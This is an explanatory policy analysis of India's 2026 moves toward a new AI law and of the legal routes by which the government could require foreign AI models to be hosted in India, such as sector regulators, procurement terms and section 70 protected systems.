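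Its infrastructure recommendations were mostly for expansion, including wider access to subsidised chips, better data sharing, datasets that reflect Indian cultures, and computing power for safety tests. It also recommended building AI into public systems such as Aadhaar and UPI. The safety work has little funding so far. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, puts the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget for "Safe & Trusted AI" at ₹20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the total.

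The official summary contains no advice on where foreign models should run or whether critical services may use them. The committee listed "geopolitical instability" among the sources of systemic risk, which fits a US cut-off. But it told regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements" such as licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. A local hosting requirement would surely count as one of these, so the government would have to argue that later events had made it necessary.

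The government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser has been more critical of foreign models. In a white paper, it warns that relying solely on them could leave Indian languages and cultures poorly represented, and that any bias in a model can spread to every application built on it. Hosting a foreign model in India would not help with either problem, because the model itself would be the same.

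According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), India's binding AI rules of 2026 are amendments to its internet rules that took effect on 20 February. They require platforms to label realistic AI-generated audio and video and to remove unlawful content within three hours of a government or court order. The rules apply to the content regardless of where the model that produced it runs.

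### How the government changed its mind

On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). In January, according to Patel's *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (2026), Vaishnaw was still arguing that law alone could not govern the digital age. He favoured a "techno-legal" approach combining legislation with technical tools made in India.

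The parliamentary committee disagreed, and in March it asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). It also raised the need to restrict foreign models from training on Indian data. Hosting the models in India would not prevent this, because a vendor could still train on prompts it logged in Mumbai, so a law would have to forbid the training itself.

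In April the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, made up of senior officials under Vaishnaw, to look for gaps in the law. It includes officials from the telecom department and the National Security Council Secretariat, who are the most concerned about critical infrastructure.

Vaishnaw publicly changed his position on 9 June. He told the news agency PTI that there was "a requirement for a new law" because the Information Technology Act dates from 2000, according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days later, so it can't have caused the change, though it may have strengthened the case for a new law. The alarm over Mythos Preview had started two months before he spoke, but he did not cite it.

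On 3 July Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said existing rules had handled the first concerns about AI and cyber security but that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He said his ministry could prepare draft legislation, but he could not comment on when it would come out (The Pioneer, 2026, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*). Six days later he said that consultations and drafting would begin.

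### The consultation paper and its delay

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, which would form the basis for future regulations. He called safety "the most important point" and deepfakes a major area of focus (The New Indian Express, 2026, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*). The paper would also cover cyber security, psychological harm and skills. In a speech, he still maintained that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*), and he wanted the industry to take the main responsibility.

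Vaishnaw was firmer on 23 October, when he told the NDTV World Summit that AI's risks now warranted a law. He said the risks had crossed a threshold, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). By then he was promising the consultation paper only "in the coming weeks". EconoTimes treats the speech as a change in the government's position. It was a change from the statement of December 2025, but Vaishnaw had said much the same in June.

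The original deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption. If MeitY shares those concerns, it may be reworking a paper that began with deepfakes to address the strongest models more directly. That could bring foreign models into the law, since the strongest are all foreign. But as with Mythos, hosting them locally would not help stop attackers abroad.

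### Whether the law will cover hosting

No minister appears to have said that the law will deal with where models run, and no draft or leak suggests that it will. On 23 October Vaishnaw mentioned banking, finance and insurance as sectors that were adopting AI quickly, but he did not propose any duties for them.

The closest an official has come to proposing a local hosting requirement is a remark by Krishnan, who once said the government was considering whether to make local storage of AI models mandatory, to reduce risks and limit the flow of data out of the country. He was answering concerns about Chinese AI platforms, and nothing connects the remark to the planned law, but it does show that a senior official has considered compelling companies as well as persuading them. A rule that covered only storage would not achieve its aim, because a vendor could store a copy of its model in Mumbai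 and still send Indian prompts to another copy abroad. The rule would have to cover inference too.

In August, IAPP noted that the law's form, scope and relationship to existing legislation were not yet known. A month earlier, it had suggested that the government might cover AI in its long-planned rewrite of the Information Technology Act.

If the law does include hosting, it will probably let the government require it later, much as the data protection law gives the government power over data transfers abroad. That would let ministers avoid a fight over hosting now and keep the option for the next cut-off.

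### Legal routes to a hosting duty

The government could require AI models to be hosted in India without waiting for the new law. It has at least four ways to do this, which differ mainly in whom they can cover.

| Route | Whom it could bind | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| A new act | Any company that sells or uses AI in India | Parliament passes a bill, and the government probably adds detailed rules |
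| Conditions from sector regulators | The firms each regulator supervises, and their vendors through contracts | The regulator issues or amends a direction |
| Government procurement terms | Companies that sell AI to government departments | Officials write the condition into a tender or a list of approved bidders |
| Protected-system rules | Organisations that run designated critical systems, and anyone who needs access to them | The government designates the system and sets security rules for it |

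#### A new act

An act could have the broadest scope, but it would be slow to take effect. The main duties in the data protection law start almost four years after Parliament passed it. At that pace, the duties in an AI law passed in 2027 would start around 2031.

A duty on foreign vendors would also be hard to enforce. According to Kumar, Krishnan acknowledged in July that many VPN providers, which route users' traffic through remote servers, serve Indian customers from abroad without registering in India. A small AI company could do the same. A duty on customers would be much easier to enforce, since an Indian bank can't move abroad to escape its regulator.

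The drafters would have to write any exceptions carefully. If the act allowed critical services to use only models hosted in India, NPCI could keep using Opus 5 through Amazon's Indian service but could no longer scan its own code with Mythos 5 unless Anthropic brought that model to India. CERT-In might lose access to Mythos as well. An exemption for security testing would solve this, but it would also let the most sensitive material, a list of unpatched flaws, leave the country.

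Parliament could go further and require vendors to leave a copy of their models' weights in India, but Anthropic would probably withdraw its models from the affected sectors rather than agree.

#### Sector regulators

RBI could act much faster. It gave firms six months to comply with its 2018 direction on payment data, and it could extend that direction to require any AI model that reads payment data to run in India. The directions RBI and SEBI issued in 2026 did not go that far, although SEBI's older cloud framework comes close for securities firms. The telecom department could attach a similar condition to operators' licences.

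This route also fits the 2025 Guidelines best, because the committee left each regulator to choose the least burdensome instrument for its own sector. If India imposes a hosting duty on banks, RBI seems the most likely source. But every regulator would have to act separately. An RBI rule would not cover hospitals or power companies, and regulators might define local hosting differently, leaving a bank with a stockbroking arm to follow two versions.

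#### Procurement terms

Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the government would choose a panel of companies and startups, and that only these could bid for departments' AI projects. Aryan reports that this would apply to both central and state departments. Officials could make local hosting a condition of joining the panel, or even require bidders to hold the weights of the models they offer. They could also use the panel to steer critical departments towards Indian models, a plan Business Standard reported in November.

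Such terms would not bind private banks or telecom operators, but these companies could still benefit, because a vendor that had set up Indian servers for government work would have an incentive to sell the same service to others. But departments would first need the GPUs. Vaishnaw estimated demand at 10,000 more, and the government was preparing a first tender for 5,000 under a five-year supply agreement, according to The New Indian Express.

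#### Protected systems

Section 70 of the Information Technology Act is the most precise of the four tools. It lets the government designate a computer system as "protected" if it affects critical information infrastructure, meaning computers whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy, public health or safety. The government can then decide who may access the system and prescribe security practices for it. Unauthorised access carries up to ten years in prison. A specialised agency, the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, oversees the protection of such systems.

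In 2022 the government used section 70 to declare systems at ICICI Bank, HDFC Bank and NPCI protected. It could add a security rule that any AI model connected to a protected system must run in India. An AI agent working inside UPI's central systems would then have to run on servers in India, while a chatbot that answers questions about credit cards could run anywhere. The same rule could cover a power grid or a telecom network, which RBI doesn't regulate.

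Copies of source code are again the difficulty, because a model can read a copy without touching the protected system. The government would need to write the rule to cover code and logs taken from the system, and a court might find that section 70 does not cover them. Even so, this approach would address the fears officials described better than a general duty would, and it would not affect most companies.

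#### Advisories and informal pressure

MeitY has also proposed amendments under which online intermediaries, such as social networks, could lose their safe harbour if they ignore its advisories, AZB & Partners report. Safe harbour protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, as long as they follow certain rules. The draft amendments were open for comment until 7 May.

This would be a poor way to impose local hosting. Each advisory would have to specify its legal basis, so MeitY would still need a law that supports a hosting duty. It is also unclear which AI services are intermediaries; the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that it depends on what the service does, according to IAPP. And safe harbour matters much less to a company whose model searches a bank's code than to one that publishes millions of users' posts.

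MeitY can get some of what it wants without a new rule. When WhatsApp announced optional usernames in June, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not attract regulatory action, and asked it to delay the Indian launch until MeitY had finished consulting, as IAPP reports. It could send a similar letter to an AI company that planned to sell a new model to Indian banks from servers abroad. The company might be free to refuse, but its customers would probably wait to see how MeitY responded.
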